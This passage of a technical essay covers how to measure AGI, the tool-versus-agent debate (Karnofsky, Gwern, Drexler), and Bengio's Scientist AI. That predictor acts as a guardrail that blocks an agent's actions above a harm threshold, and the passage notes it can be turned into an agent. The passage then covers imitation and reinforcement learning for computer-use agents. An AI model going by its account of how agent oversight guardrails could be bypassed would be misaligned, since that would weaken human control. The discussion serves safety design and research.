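So the zero depends partly on where we draw the boundary of the system. If the harness and its notebook count as part of the system, the balance-sheet question becomes quite easy. Todd guessed, without measuring it, that GPT-5.4 in an agent harness would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, though he doubted that it would reach full marks. In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% therefore describes a 2025 model, and it would be a mistake to use it as an estimate for current ones.

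Within the ten abilities, planning a sequence of actions and adapting to feedback are each worth 1 point out of 100. A system could therefore score 98% on this measure and fail both, though they are the items closest to what an agent does. In the adaptation item, the solver has to work out an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 got the point for planning and missed the one for adaptation.

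The framework also has no official dataset. It describes tasks, and anyone can grade a system on them by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This protects against developers training on the test questions, but it also means that two careful graders may reach different totals.

### What happens when you change the average

The total of 57% is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. The geometric mean multiplies the scores instead, here as fractions of 10, and takes the tenth root:

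(0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3)^(1/10) = 0

A zero on one ability can reduce the overall score to 0%, whatever the other scores are. The choice between 57% and 0% depends on whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Speed can't replace memory in an assistant that has to know in June what it learned in March, but weak hearing matters little in an assistant that only handles documents.

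Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability everywhere. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

AGIₚ = (average of each score raised to the power p)^(1/p)

The generalized mean of the scores is the arithmetic mean at p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and is the harmonic mean at p = −1. Weak scores lower the result more as p decreases. The final score is the average of the results over all p from −1 to 1, which is 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

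Strict averages depend most on the difference between a score of zero and one just above it, which is where tests are least reliable. A true zero would make GPT-5's geometric mean 0%, so Fourati replaces the zero with a tiny constant and gets 16%. (He also starts from a total of 58%, one point above the published figure.) With the ten scores in the table, a constant of one millionth gives about 15%, and one billionth gives about 8%. If GPT-5 had scored 1% on memory storage, its geometric mean would have been about 39%, while its arithmetic mean would have risen by a tenth of a point.

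Fourati supports his figure by comparing it with harder tests. GPT-5's strongest version scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a later edition of Chollet's puzzles, and that score is closer to his 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because the percentage of puzzles solved is not a percentage of human ability, and harder puzzles would have given a lower score.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to giving every ability equal weight. He compares intelligence to a biological species, whose typical features occur together because something, such as shared ancestry, keeps them together. Philosophers call such a group of features a homeostatic property cluster. On his account, a generally intelligent system has a set of abilities and mechanisms that keep them working under stress. He would give more weight to abilities that many others depend on.

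Reynolds's sample weights run from 14% for reasoning to 6% for speed. He considers the inability to retain anything a far worse failing than slowness, yet he gives memory storage only 7%, less than it gets under equal weighting. Applying his weights to GPT-5's scores raises its total to about 64%.

| Way of combining GPT-5's scores | Total |
| --- | --- |
| Reynolds's sample weights | 64% |
| Equal weights, arithmetic mean | 57% |
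| Fourati's average over many means | 24% |
| Geometric mean with a true zero | 0% |

The more useful part of Reynolds's proposal is a set of repeat tests. In one, a tester teaches a system something, checks that it has learned it, and asks again after one, three and seven days in fresh sessions without tools. If the system scores 0.8 at first and then 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, it has kept 75%, 50% and 25% of what it learned, an average of 50%. A test given in a single session can't measure this retention. Reynolds reports no measurements of real systems, but he does make predictions. For instance, if two systems have equal totals but clearly different stability, the more stable one should do better on long tasks within six months of deployment. If it doesn't, that would count against his account.

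He also has a sensible way to decide whether a notebook or database counts as part of a system's ability. He would damage it, then remove it, and see how far the system's score drops each time. If the score drops from 80% to 70% and then 65%, the system was using the database as an aid. If it drops from 80% to 45% and then 20%, most of the system's performance depended on the database.

Hendrycks and colleagues had already conceded much of this in their paper. They describe their weights as one of many possible choices, warn that a system that scored 90% in total but had no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. Khoja and Hiscott, one of whom is a co-author of the definition, go further, writing that the full system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link.

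The choice of average also matters less near the top of the scale. A system with full marks on all ten abilities gets 100% under every weighting and every mean. Even with equal weights, a total above 95% requires more than half marks on each ability, because the other nine can supply only 90 points. Khoja and Hiscott use this threshold for their forecast. They expect ordinary engineering to close every gap except memory storage, which they think needs a breakthrough. Khoja gives a 50% chance that some company will release a model above the threshold by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The choice of average matters much more for a claim such as "halfway to AGI", which is true under one average and false under another.

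### How much of the problem people solved first

Roitblat thinks all such scores credit the machine with work that people did, which he calls "anthropogenic debt". People choose the training data, the network design, the task, the measure of success and the prompt. The machine's only job on his list is to adjust parameters.

One of Roitblat's examples is a set of picture puzzles called Bongard problems. The solver sees two groups of six drawings and has to say what the drawings in one group share and those in the other lack. In 2018 a programmer got a neural network to do fairly well at them, but only after he had turned the open question into a choice between two pictures and trained the network on a million images made from 24 kinds of shape. Roitblat thinks most of the intelligence in that result came from the programmer.

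The objection is strongest for ill-structured problems, where nobody has said what would count as a solution. For example, "Why are we short of cash every March?" has no clear test of success, unlike "Reconcile the bank account". A good bookkeeper would first have to decide whether to look at late payers, tax dates or the owner's holidays.

A 2026 result in *Continual Learning Exam* supports part of this. The best agent earned its score on problems that people had framed, using memory procedures that people had written. But such a system does more than adjust its parameters, which happens during training. In use, the agent breaks the assignment into steps, chooses which application to open and recovers from some of its mistakes, without anyone laying out that sequence for it.

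People also depend on methods and goals that others supplied. A bookkeeper didn't invent double-entry accounting and usually doesn't choose the assignment. If using inherited methods ruled out general intelligence, hardly anyone would have it. It seems better to treat this dependence as a matter of degree, and to ask of any impressive result who set the goal, who broke it into steps, who supplied the tools and who checked the answer.

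Roitblat also made a firmer prediction, about problems that require a new way of looking. One example is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are cut off a chessboard. Trying every arrangement would take ages, but each domino covers one dark and one light square, and the missing corners are the same colour, so it's impossible. He held that models could repeat insights like this from their training text but couldn't solve an insight problem that has no known answer. This is the part of his case most likely to go out of date. A single counterexample would refute it, even if a mathematician had picked the problem and written it down.

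Roitblat's last argument is that although a general intelligence would pass the test, it is a fallacy to infer that whatever passes is a general intelligence. He is right that passing isn't proof, but it can still be evidence if the questions are new. Suppose a system that had only memorised old questions would get 20% of freshly written ones right, and a system with the general skill would get 80%. Each correct answer then multiplies the odds of general skill over memorisation by four, and five in a row multiply them by about a thousand if the questions are independent. Some other shortcut might explain the score just as well, so the tester has to think of the likely shortcuts and write questions that defeat them.

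### Claims that AGI has already arrived

When Todd wrote his essay, people on X were calling Claude Code and GPT-5.3 AGI. He compared the systems of the time with four prominent definitions and concluded that they met none. Two are the DeepMind levels and the ten abilities. The third, from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, requires a system at least as good as people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The fourth, from OpenAI, requires highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which Todd reads as a system you would rather hire than a person for almost any job. His conclusion covers models up to about GPT-5.4, and later ones need a new comparison.

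The economic definition can give a different result from the others in both directions. A system might match an educated adult in every ability but cost too much to employ. And Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. They were responding to reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit.

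Some people reply that the models are already intelligent enough and need only the right software around them. Todd answers that some of the gaps are in the models' own skills, and that if nobody has built the software yet, then nobody has built AGI yet. A commenter on his essay argued that "human level" means little until somebody specifies the tools and the time, because a mathematician is far more capable with a pencil than without one, and more capable still with a computer algebra program. A fair comparison between the assistant and the bookkeeper would give both the ledger software, the mailbox and the whole month.

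## Deciding whether the system needs to choose actions

A system can be competent at a huge range of tasks and still only answer questions. In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described two kinds of program that both calculate which action would best achieve a chosen result. A "tool" then shows the calculation to a person, while an "agent" carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes, shows the driver the best one and has no goal that deceiving anyone would serve. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always build a tool instead of an agent, and that a tool AGI would be extremely useful and far safer.

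The essayist Gwern Branwen quotes this proposal at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) and disagrees with it.

### What a system gains by acting

A system that can choose actions can collect data it lacks. Suppose the tax office's website rejects attachments above an unpublished size limit, somewhere between 1 and 1,024 kilobytes. An assistant that can upload test files starts with one of 512 kilobytes. If that goes through, it tries 768, and it keeps halving the range until it finds the exact limit after 10 uploads. An assistant that only watches the firm's ordinary uploads has to wait until a file exactly at the limit gets through and a file one kilobyte larger fails. If all sizes are equally common, that takes about 1,500 uploads on average. Gwern cites similar theoretical results: when a learner picks its own examples, the number it needs to reach an error of ε can fall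 from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

Acting can also separate cause from correlation. Suppose the firm's records cover 200 invoices, and the bookkeeper sent payment reminders for half of them.

| | Paid on time | Paid late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reminder | 80 | 20 |
| No reminder | 40 | 60 |

Reminders may raise the chance of on-time payment from 40% to 80%. Or they may do nothing, and the bookkeeper may send them only to established customers, who pay on time 80% of the time anyway, while new customers do so 40% of the time. If half the invoices go to each group, both explanations fit this table exactly, and another thousand invoices handled the same way wouldn't show which is right. Recording which customers are new wouldn't either, because the bookkeeper never reminds a new customer.

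The firm can distinguish the two stories by sending a reminder for each of the next 100 invoices, whoever the customer is. About 80 customers should pay on time if reminders work, and about 60 (the average of 80% and 40%) if they don't. Either number would typically vary by 4 or 5 by chance. In the notation of causal inference, P(on time | reminder) is 0.8 under both stories, but P(on time | do(reminder)) differs between them, where "do" means that somebody set the value instead of observing it.

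Many tasks consist of taking actions. Gwern writes that people want to be at their destination rather than just get excellent advice about the route. Similarly, a firm wants its bills paid, and a list of bills to pay leaves most of that work undone.

Only the last point requires handing over control, and only if people don't want to do the work themselves. A person could upload the test files or send the reminders, so the disagreement is largely about whether people can act quickly and well enough.

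### Gwern's argument that agents will win

Gwern argues that they can't, and that agents will beat tools both commercially and at thinking.

The commercial incentive to let a system act without a person approving each decision grows as the software improves. If approval takes half the total time, removing the person makes the process twice as fast. If better software then shortens everything else until approval takes 90% of the time, removing the person makes it 10 times as fast. The person may also stop improving the decisions. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, the humans' mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

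The argument about thinking is that a learner does better if it can choose what data to study, how long to compute and which outside resources to consult. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

That is a big assumption, because an agent that hasn't learned when to stop can do worse than an adviser. The proof also compares only performance and leaves out any damage done along the way. Many of Gwern's examples are actions only in a loose sense. They include a network's "attention", which gives some parts of an input more weight, and automatic adjustment of the size of training steps. A system can use both and still only give advice.

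His stronger examples involve new data. AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that the human records didn't contain. It could do this safely in simulation because the rules of Go are completely known, but nobody has a comparable simulator for the firm's customers.

The commercial prediction has held up better. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that AI companies are trying to make their models agentic because users want it. The page comes from campaigners who consider this dangerous, but products such as Claude Code and Codex, which both edit files and run programs, support them on this point.

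A tool could also recommend that its owner let it act, according to *Tools want to become agents*. The paper imagines an owner asking a tool for the best plan that uses only resources the owner controls. One of those resources is the tool itself, which may be quicker and more capable than the others, so the best plan may be to let it act. This requires only that the tool answer accurately and the owner follow its answer, not that the tool have a hidden desire to act.

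### Drexler's bounded services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes how very general capability could exist without a generally capable agent. It would come from many services, each with a bounded task. One service might read receipts, another match payments and another draft letters to late payers. If the tax form changed, a service that develops other services would produce one to handle the new form. Together, the services could eventually do nearly any task, though none of them would pursue its own goal across all those tasks.

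Gwern summarizes the report as saying that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. This makes some sense, because a firm that needs its receipts categorized gains nothing from a system that makes long-term plans, and a service with a fixed task and budget is easier to test.

If the services pass work to each other all month, a person or a piece of software has to decide which of them runs next. If a person decides, Gwern's point about slow approvals applies. If software decides, the collection as a whole receives observations and chooses actions, so it is an agent under the definition used here, even if none of the services is one. In a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, Drexler writes that he takes the importance of agent-focused concerns for granted.

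In *Continual Learning Exam*, a single agent with one underlying model could attempt work from many professions. This is evidence against a future of many narrow systems, though the agent still relied on separate applications for much of the work. Dividing a job into bounded parts is still useful for safety, because people can inspect what passes between them.

### Scientist AI

Also on safety grounds, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single, very capable predictor called Scientist AI. The paper argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, affordances (the range of things a system can do) and goal-directedness. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and its only action would be to state probabilities.

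It has two parts. A **world model** generates theories that could explain the data. An **inference machine** then answers questions by averaging over those theories, giving each a weight proportional to

2^(−length of the theory in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

Suppose an email asks the firm to pay £6,000 into a supplier's new bank account. Either the supplier has changed banks or a thief has taken over its mailbox. Both theories explain the email equally well, but the theft takes 3 more bits to describe, so it gets one-eighth the weight of the other theory, and the probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. If the firm would lose its money 90% of the time in a theft and never otherwise, the chance of a loss is 0.9 × 1/9, or 10%. A system that kept only its best theory would have put the risk at zero. Bengio and colleagues want to use this kind of estimate as a guardrail. An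 agent would propose an action, the predictor would estimate the probability of harm, and the action would go ahead only if the estimate was below a limit.

The design also treats a claim as evidence rather than as truth. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company states that its product is safe. The data records that the company said this and leaves open whether the product is safe.

The June 2026 version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, puts its main requirement on training. The predictor learns only from a fixed dataset and a prior. After deployment, its answers never generate training signals, and the results of using it never influence the selection of later predictors. This would rule out the video platform described earlier, which retrained its model on clicks the model had helped to cause. It would also rule out trying several versions live and keeping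 the most accurate, a restriction companies may find hard to follow because most want to know which version worked.

A predictor that can't act can still help identify causes. Bengio and colleagues would have it propose experiments for people to carry out, favouring those likely to reduce the uncertainty between theories. If the two stories about reminders start out equally likely, it takes 1 bit of information to settle which is true. Another ordinary invoice gives 0 bits. A reminder to a customer picked at random gives about 0.03 bits on average, and a reminder to a new customer gives about 0.12, because only new customers would behave differently under the two stories. The predictor can calculate these figures and propose reminders to new customers for the bookkeeper to send.

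How much of this works in practice is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that researchers had tried the inference methods only on short theories in particular domains, with networks much smaller than the leading models. Their guarantee that the probabilities become correct holds only in the limit of unlimited computing power. LawZero, Bengio's organisation, announced a formal safety case in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (July 2026), but a mathematical framework doesn't show that a large predictor trained this way will be competent.

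The predictor is also easy to turn into an agent. As Bengio and colleagues point out, a user can repeatedly ask what an agent would do to achieve some goal, have software carry out each answer and feed the results into the next question. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the *80,000 Hours* podcast in 2026, says the biggest practical objection is that people want agents. To accommodate this demand, Bengio's more recent proposal puts any necessary agency in separate software that people can audit, and uses the predictor to check what that software proposes. Bengio believes this keeps the safety guarantees, but Wiblin reports that critics doubt the proposal is technically sound and worry that it will arrive too late to matter.

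### Advice that makes itself true

A prediction can influence the thing it predicts, an effect called performativity, even if nobody turns the predictor into an agent. Gwern points out that Google Maps, Karnofsky's own example, can make traffic worse for everyone if enough drivers follow its advice.

For Scientist AI the problem is subtler, because several incompatible predictions can each be accurate. Suppose a predictor publishes the chance that a supplier will go bankrupt this year. If it publishes 5%, lenders keep extending credit and the chance is 5%. If it publishes 90%, they withdraw their credit and the chance is 90%. Accuracy alone can't determine which figure to publish.

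Bengio and colleagues suggest asking instead how likely bankruptcy would be if nobody saw the answer. That question might have a single answer, say 10%. A second copy of the predictor can then assess whether showing that answer to people would cause harm. However, the 10% is no longer a forecast of what will happen once lenders have read it. The method can also fail if the imagined situation contradicts the predictor's data. A conditional probability is a ratio, which becomes 0/0 if the condition has a probability of zero, so any answer would fit.

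So the training rule removes a reason for the predictor to steer people, but its answers still have effects. A comment under Karnofsky's proposal, *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, describes a tool-like design as one that separates the search for a good answer from the choice of how to present it. A system that chose its wording for the effect on the reader would be acting on the reader, even if it only produced text.

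### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

The need for interventions might limit what a system can learn from a fixed dataset. The computer scientist Judea Pearl argues that a system that only fits observed data can't learn more than associations, whatever objective it optimises.

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found an important exception. Data from the internet includes accounts of experiments, and the results of an experiment are still evidence about causes for someone who only reads about them. A system might therefore learn by imitation how to experiment, and later discover new causes by running its own experiments.

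One study tested whether a network could learn to experiment by copying recordings of an expert program. It used simulated systems of five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed from episode to episode. The expert first set each variable in turn to see what else changed. Then it received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention. The network learned from the recordings alone, and in all of them D had no influence on E, even indirectly. It was then tested in new systems where D was the main influence on E. It ran the experiments, discovered the link and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best strategy much better than they matched rules based on correlation. A follow-up experiment showed that the network needed to intervene during the test rather than just watch.

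The team also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. In its task, an object earned a reward for being the odd one out in colour, shape or texture, and the model had to experiment to find out which of these mattered. Four worked examples covered two of the three features. The model could then solve the task for the third, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

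These were small worlds with few possible experiments, and the recordings came from an expert that experimented well. Lampinen and colleagues don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, and they expect systems with some active training to be more robust. Still, the result weakens the argument that a system has to act during training to act sensibly later.

AI systems have since begun to run their own laboratory experiments. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes systems connected to automated laboratories. They generate hypotheses, design and run experiments, process the results and start again. ARIA calls these early signs. They are also weak evidence about passive learning on its own, because developers now usually give language models some active training too.

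### Systems A, B and M

If both observing and acting are useful, a system needs a way to decide between them. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) proposes a three-part design based on how animals and children learn.

**System A** learns by observing data, finding patterns and predicting what will come next, but it cannot choose the data it needs and struggles to separate cause from correlation. **System B** learns by acting towards a goal. It can discover solutions that appear in no dataset, but it often needs an enormous number of attempts. The two systems can partly make up for each other's weaknesses. System A can give System B a compact description of the world and predict the results of possible actions, so that System B has fewer actions to try. System B can collect informative data for System A.

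**System M** decides when to use each. It monitors a few signals, such as prediction error and uncertainty, but doesn't process the images or ledgers itself. It uses these signals to switch the connections among System A, System B and a memory of past episodes. In the bookkeeping firm, System A might predict payment dates well until a new kind of customer appears. When its errors rise, System M would have System B try an action, such as sending a reminder, and then pass the results to System A.

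Engineers now do this job by fixing the order of a model's training stages and preparing the data for each. Dupoux and colleagues want the system to make such choices itself while it is in use. Their System M would keep fixed rules throughout one system's "lifetime", while Systems A and B learned. An outer process, modelled on evolution, would simulate many lifetimes and adjust the starting state of all three parts. This could take a huge amount of computation, because each lifetime provides only one data point and the process might need millions.

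The designers of this system haven't built it. They call the design a blueprint and think fully autonomous learning across many domains is probably decades away. Parts of the system exist. For example, DeepMind's MuZero combines a learned model of a game with planning, but engineers decided in advance how its parts work together.

One proposal is to test Systems A, B and M separately before testing them together. System A should generalise from little data, System B should adapt to new tasks after a few attempts with rare rewards, and System M should switch modes efficiently when the environment changes. Tests of the complete system could then compare it with people on the number of attempts needed to learn a new video game, or with children on the hours of exposure needed to learn a language.

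A good result on those tests might come from better versions of Systems A and B alone. To test whether System M helps, a researcher could keep A and B unchanged and compare System M with a fixed schedule written by an engineer. If the schedule did just as well in changing environments, the case for a separate controller would be weak.

### When a fixed predictor is enough

Someone choosing a system today can usually settle the matter by looking at the job. A fixed predictor is enough if all of these hold:

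- The answer is the product, or a person or simple rule can act on it in time.
- People can specify the questions in advance, without needing each result to decide what to ask next.
- The data cover the cases that will come up. If the question is what to change, they include results of changing it, or some other sound basis for inferring the effect.
- The predictions have little influence on what they predict, or the owner can measure that influence.
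- Conditions stay similar enough between retrainings.

Sorting receipts meets these conditions as long as the firm's receipts stay much the same. Predicting who will pay late can meet them too. Once the bookkeeper has tried reminders on all kinds of customers, a fixed function fitted to the results can estimate who is worth reminding. To measure the effect of its predictions, the firm can ignore them for a random tenth of its invoices and compare the payment dates with those of the rest.

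The check on suspicious payments needs only a very limited action. A rule that holds any payment with more than a 1% risk of loss is enough, and the bookkeeper can handle the held payments. Reconciling the bank account fails the second condition, because what the assistant finds in the mailbox determines where it should look next. A person could still make those choices with a predictor's help, but if the firm wants software to do the whole job, the software has to choose actions.

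## Training a system to act

The most direct way to teach an assistant bookkeeping is imitation learning from recordings of the bookkeeper at work. This is ordinary supervised learning, with the history so far as the input and the bookkeeper's next action as the label. A policy that picks the right action 99% of the time on recordings it wasn't trained on may still do the job badly, because what it sees next then depends on its own actions rather than the bookkeeper's.

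### What a 1% error rate costs

If an assistant has a 1% chance of making an error at each step of a 100-step job, it finishes without any error with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. In the other runs, the damage depends on what happens after the first error.

If the assistant never recovers, it loses that step and all the later ones. The chance that it has gone wrong by step t is 1 − 0.99^t, so the average number of lost steps is

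(1 − 0.99) + (1 − 0.99²) + … + (1 − 0.99^100) ≈ 37

The two 37s match only because the error rate is one in 100 and the job has 100 steps. An assistant that recovers from each error at once loses 1 step on average, but it would score the same 99% on the recordings as one that doesn't.

The difference grows with the length of the job. An assistant that never recovers loses about half a step on a 10-step job and about 70 times as much on a 100-step job.

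Recovery is hard to learn from recordings of a good expert, because they contain few mistakes to recover from. The bookkeeper almost never matches the printer's payment without looking for the credit note, so the recordings hardly ever show a ledger with £180 wrongly outstanding, or how to undo the match. Once the assistant has made this mistake, it is in a situation unlike its training data and is more likely to make further mistakes.

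Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put limits on the damage. J is the expected total cost of a policy over T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. For plain imitation, ε is the chance that the learner's action differs from the expert's in the situations that the expert encounters. Then:

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

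With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the extra cost could be as high as 100, or 1 for every step. The bound comes from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell, and nobody can improve it in general, because on some problems the extra cost grows with the square of T.

A second bound applies if ε is the learner's error rate in the situations that the learner itself encounters:

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, the average loss in our example is at most 1 step. If the bookkeeper needs 5 steps to undo a wrong match, the average loss is at most 5 steps. But if a mistake is irreversible, such as a payment to a thief's account, u can be as large as T, and then the second bound is no better than the first.

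### Collecting the expert's corrections

To get a low error rate in the learner's own situations, the developer needs training data from them. Ross and colleagues proposed a procedure called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Record the expert doing the job and train a policy to copy the recordings.
2. Let the policy do the job. In early rounds, the expert can take some of the actions, so that a poor policy doesn't spend all its time in irrelevant situations.
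3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in every situation that came up.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat, then keep the policy that does best in a separate test.

After the first round, the bookkeeper might see the wrongly matched £180 and label that situation "undo the match". The next policy has an example of recovery to copy.

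The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT. After that many rounds, at least one of the resulting policies meets the second bound, give or take a constant, where ε is the error rate of the best single policy on the situations from all the rounds. This form of the proof assumes unlimited runs in each round. If the network can't represent what the expert does in those situations, more rounds won't help. In tests, the method beat earlier ones at steering a car in a racing game, where it copied a person, and at playing Super Mario Bros., where it copied a planning program.

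Labelling takes a lot of the bookkeeper's time. Ten rounds of five 100-step runs would require 5,000 judgements, and the policy would still only learn to do what the bookkeeper would do. Reinforcement learning needs no labels for individual actions, so it can perform better than the expert, but it needs a reward.

### Making good runs more likely

Dupoux and colleagues give the standard objective of reinforcement learning, which is to maximise the expected sum of rewards:

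J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ × r(sₜ, aₜ)]

J is now a quantity to maximise rather than a cost to minimise. The state sₜ is the situation at step t. The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 30 steps adds 0.74 to the sum.

It is not obvious how to improve the weights for this objective, because the firm's reward depends on what the bank's website and the printer do, and nobody can back-propagate through the printer. **Policy gradient** methods get round this by changing only the probabilities of the actions:

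change in weights ∝ average over runs of [(R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)]

R is the total reward of a run, and b is a baseline, such as the reward of a typical run. ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) is the direction of change in the weights that would make action aₜ more likely after history hₜ. The update makes every action in a run more likely if the run's reward was above the baseline, and less likely if it was below. The developer then runs the new policy and repeats the calculation. An action can earn a reward only if the policy tries it, so some exploration is necessary.

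*CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this method to train agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agent tries each task several times, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. Each run's score is its reward minus this baseline, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 2 of 8 runs succeed, each success scores +1.73 and each failure scores −0.58. If all 8 fail, every run scores 0 and the policy learns nothing from them. The method also limits how far one batch of runs can move the policy, and penalises the policy for moving too far from a reference model.

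### Which action earned the reward?

Every action in a run gets the run's score. If the run succeeds, training reinforces opening the wrong folder as much as the search that found the credit note. Working out which actions led to the reward is called **credit assignment**.

Averaging over many runs can tell a useful action from a lucky one, but slowly. Suppose searching the mailbox raises the chance that the account balances from 40% to 60%. Detecting that difference at two standard errors takes about 100 runs, half with the search and half without. Detecting an increase of only 2 points takes about 10,000 runs. Real training adjusts many actions at once instead of testing them one by one, but it has the same difficulty.

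More detailed rewards help. Wang and colleagues split each task into parts and gave a score between 0 and 1, so an unfinished run that did most of the task could score higher than one that did nothing. Starting with a policy that sometimes succeeds also helps, which is one reason developers usually use imitation before reinforcement learning.

### The stages of training a language-model agent

Pretraining on text gives a language model a lot of relevant knowledge, such as what an invoice is and how people use a spreadsheet. The model then learns to imitate records of an agent at work. In *MintAct* (2026), which describes an agent for phones and desktop computers, these records came from a stronger "teacher" model. The agent then practised by reinforcement learning on around 16,300 tasks, and a language model judged whether the agent had completed each one.

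Wang and colleagues followed the same order with two models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt their tasks and kept 3,578 successful runs for imitation. Then they used 10,858 tasks for reinforcement learning. (DAgger would have asked Claude to correct the Qwen models' own runs, which could have shown them how to recover from their own mistakes.)

They measured the results on OSWorld-Verified, a set of mostly short desktop tasks, and on WebArena, a set of browser tasks that they didn't use in training.

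| Model | OSWorld-Verified, before → after | WebArena, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller (35 billion parameters) | 54.5% → 62.1% | 40.8% → 44.5% |
| Larger (397 billion parameters) | 62.2% → 72.6% | 54.0% → 56.0% |

The training clearly worked, but the gains on WebArena were much smaller. Wang and colleagues also found that going from 10 to 80 practice environments helped more than adding runs in the same environments. This fits a concern in *SoftwareGym* (2026) that agents trained repeatedly on a fixed set of programs may learn their quirks. *SoftwareGym* addresses this by generating new desktop applications.

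During reinforcement learning, the agents began to put several actions into one request. This unplanned change shortened their runs by 33–45% with no loss of performance.

### Building places to practise

Real websites are poor places for thousands of practice runs because they require logins, limit the number of requests and change from day to day. A practice run might also buy something or delete somebody's data.

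Developers build copies of real applications to train agents. Wang and colleagues had AI coding agents make 94 mock web applications. One agent researched the real application and wrote a specification, another wrote the program, and a third clicked on everything and reported what didn't match. A developer can start a copy in any state, so the same mock mail program can open with an empty inbox or a large backlog. The program can also keep parallel runs separate, so that one agent's deletions don't affect another's inbox.

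Several other teams have done something similar:

- *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) has a coding agent rebuild real sites from screenshots. It acknowledges that the copies aren't identical to the originals.
- *Weblica* (2026) uses 2,560 generated websites with 44,227 training tasks. Setting up or resetting one takes about 50 to 150 milliseconds.
- *Fara-1.5* (2026) has only six environments, including email and scheduling, but fills them with detailed, consistent data.
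- *WebHarbor* (2026) offers 153 reconstructions of real websites, which people checked for quality.

The bookkeeping firm would need a copy of its own ledger, bank feed and mailbox. It would also need a simulated printer that sends credit notes a day late, so the assistant could learn to wait for them.

### Patel's argument about replayable domains

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2026, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, that the need for such copies explains why progress on computer use had been much slower than on programming. It is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item from a shop, but Patel said a domain has to be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that a developer must be able to run many attempts in parallel from the same starting point.

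Programming meets this condition because a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a program with a missing feature and see which ones add it. They couldn't all practise the same checkout on Amazon's website, because Amazon would detect and block them. Patel expected rapid progress on computer use once AI systems could build accurate copies of common applications, but at the time he thought building them was very labour-intensive.

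For other jobs, he thinks no adequate copy is possible. Starting a company or winning an election depends on how the world responds, and the result may take years to arrive. Nobody can rerun an election a thousand times to find out which speech mattered, so credit assignment has to work from a single run. Current training methods need a great many examples, so he thinks they can't teach such skills directly.

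Patel discusses the obvious reply to his argument, that an agent trained on enough replayable tasks might learn general skills, such as making plans and recovering from mistakes, and use them in a job it has never practised. AI companies are betting on this, and he calls it an open empirical question. The *CUA-Gym* results give a little support to both sides, because practice in copied applications helped only slightly on unfamiliar browser tasks.

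Patel also mentions other possible reasons for the slow progress. Models see less high-quality visual data in pretraining, and video fills their context faster than text does. The copies were already becoming cheaper when he wrote, since *CUA-Gym*, *Weblica* and the work on recreated websites all appeared between March and May 2026. This weakens his description of the cost but fits his forecast of how the problem would end.

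### A harder test of computer use

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, tests agents on 108 long computer tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, which resembles our assistant's job, the agent has to file an expense claim by combining receipts, bank records and an earlier report, and a new email can change the task while the agent is working.

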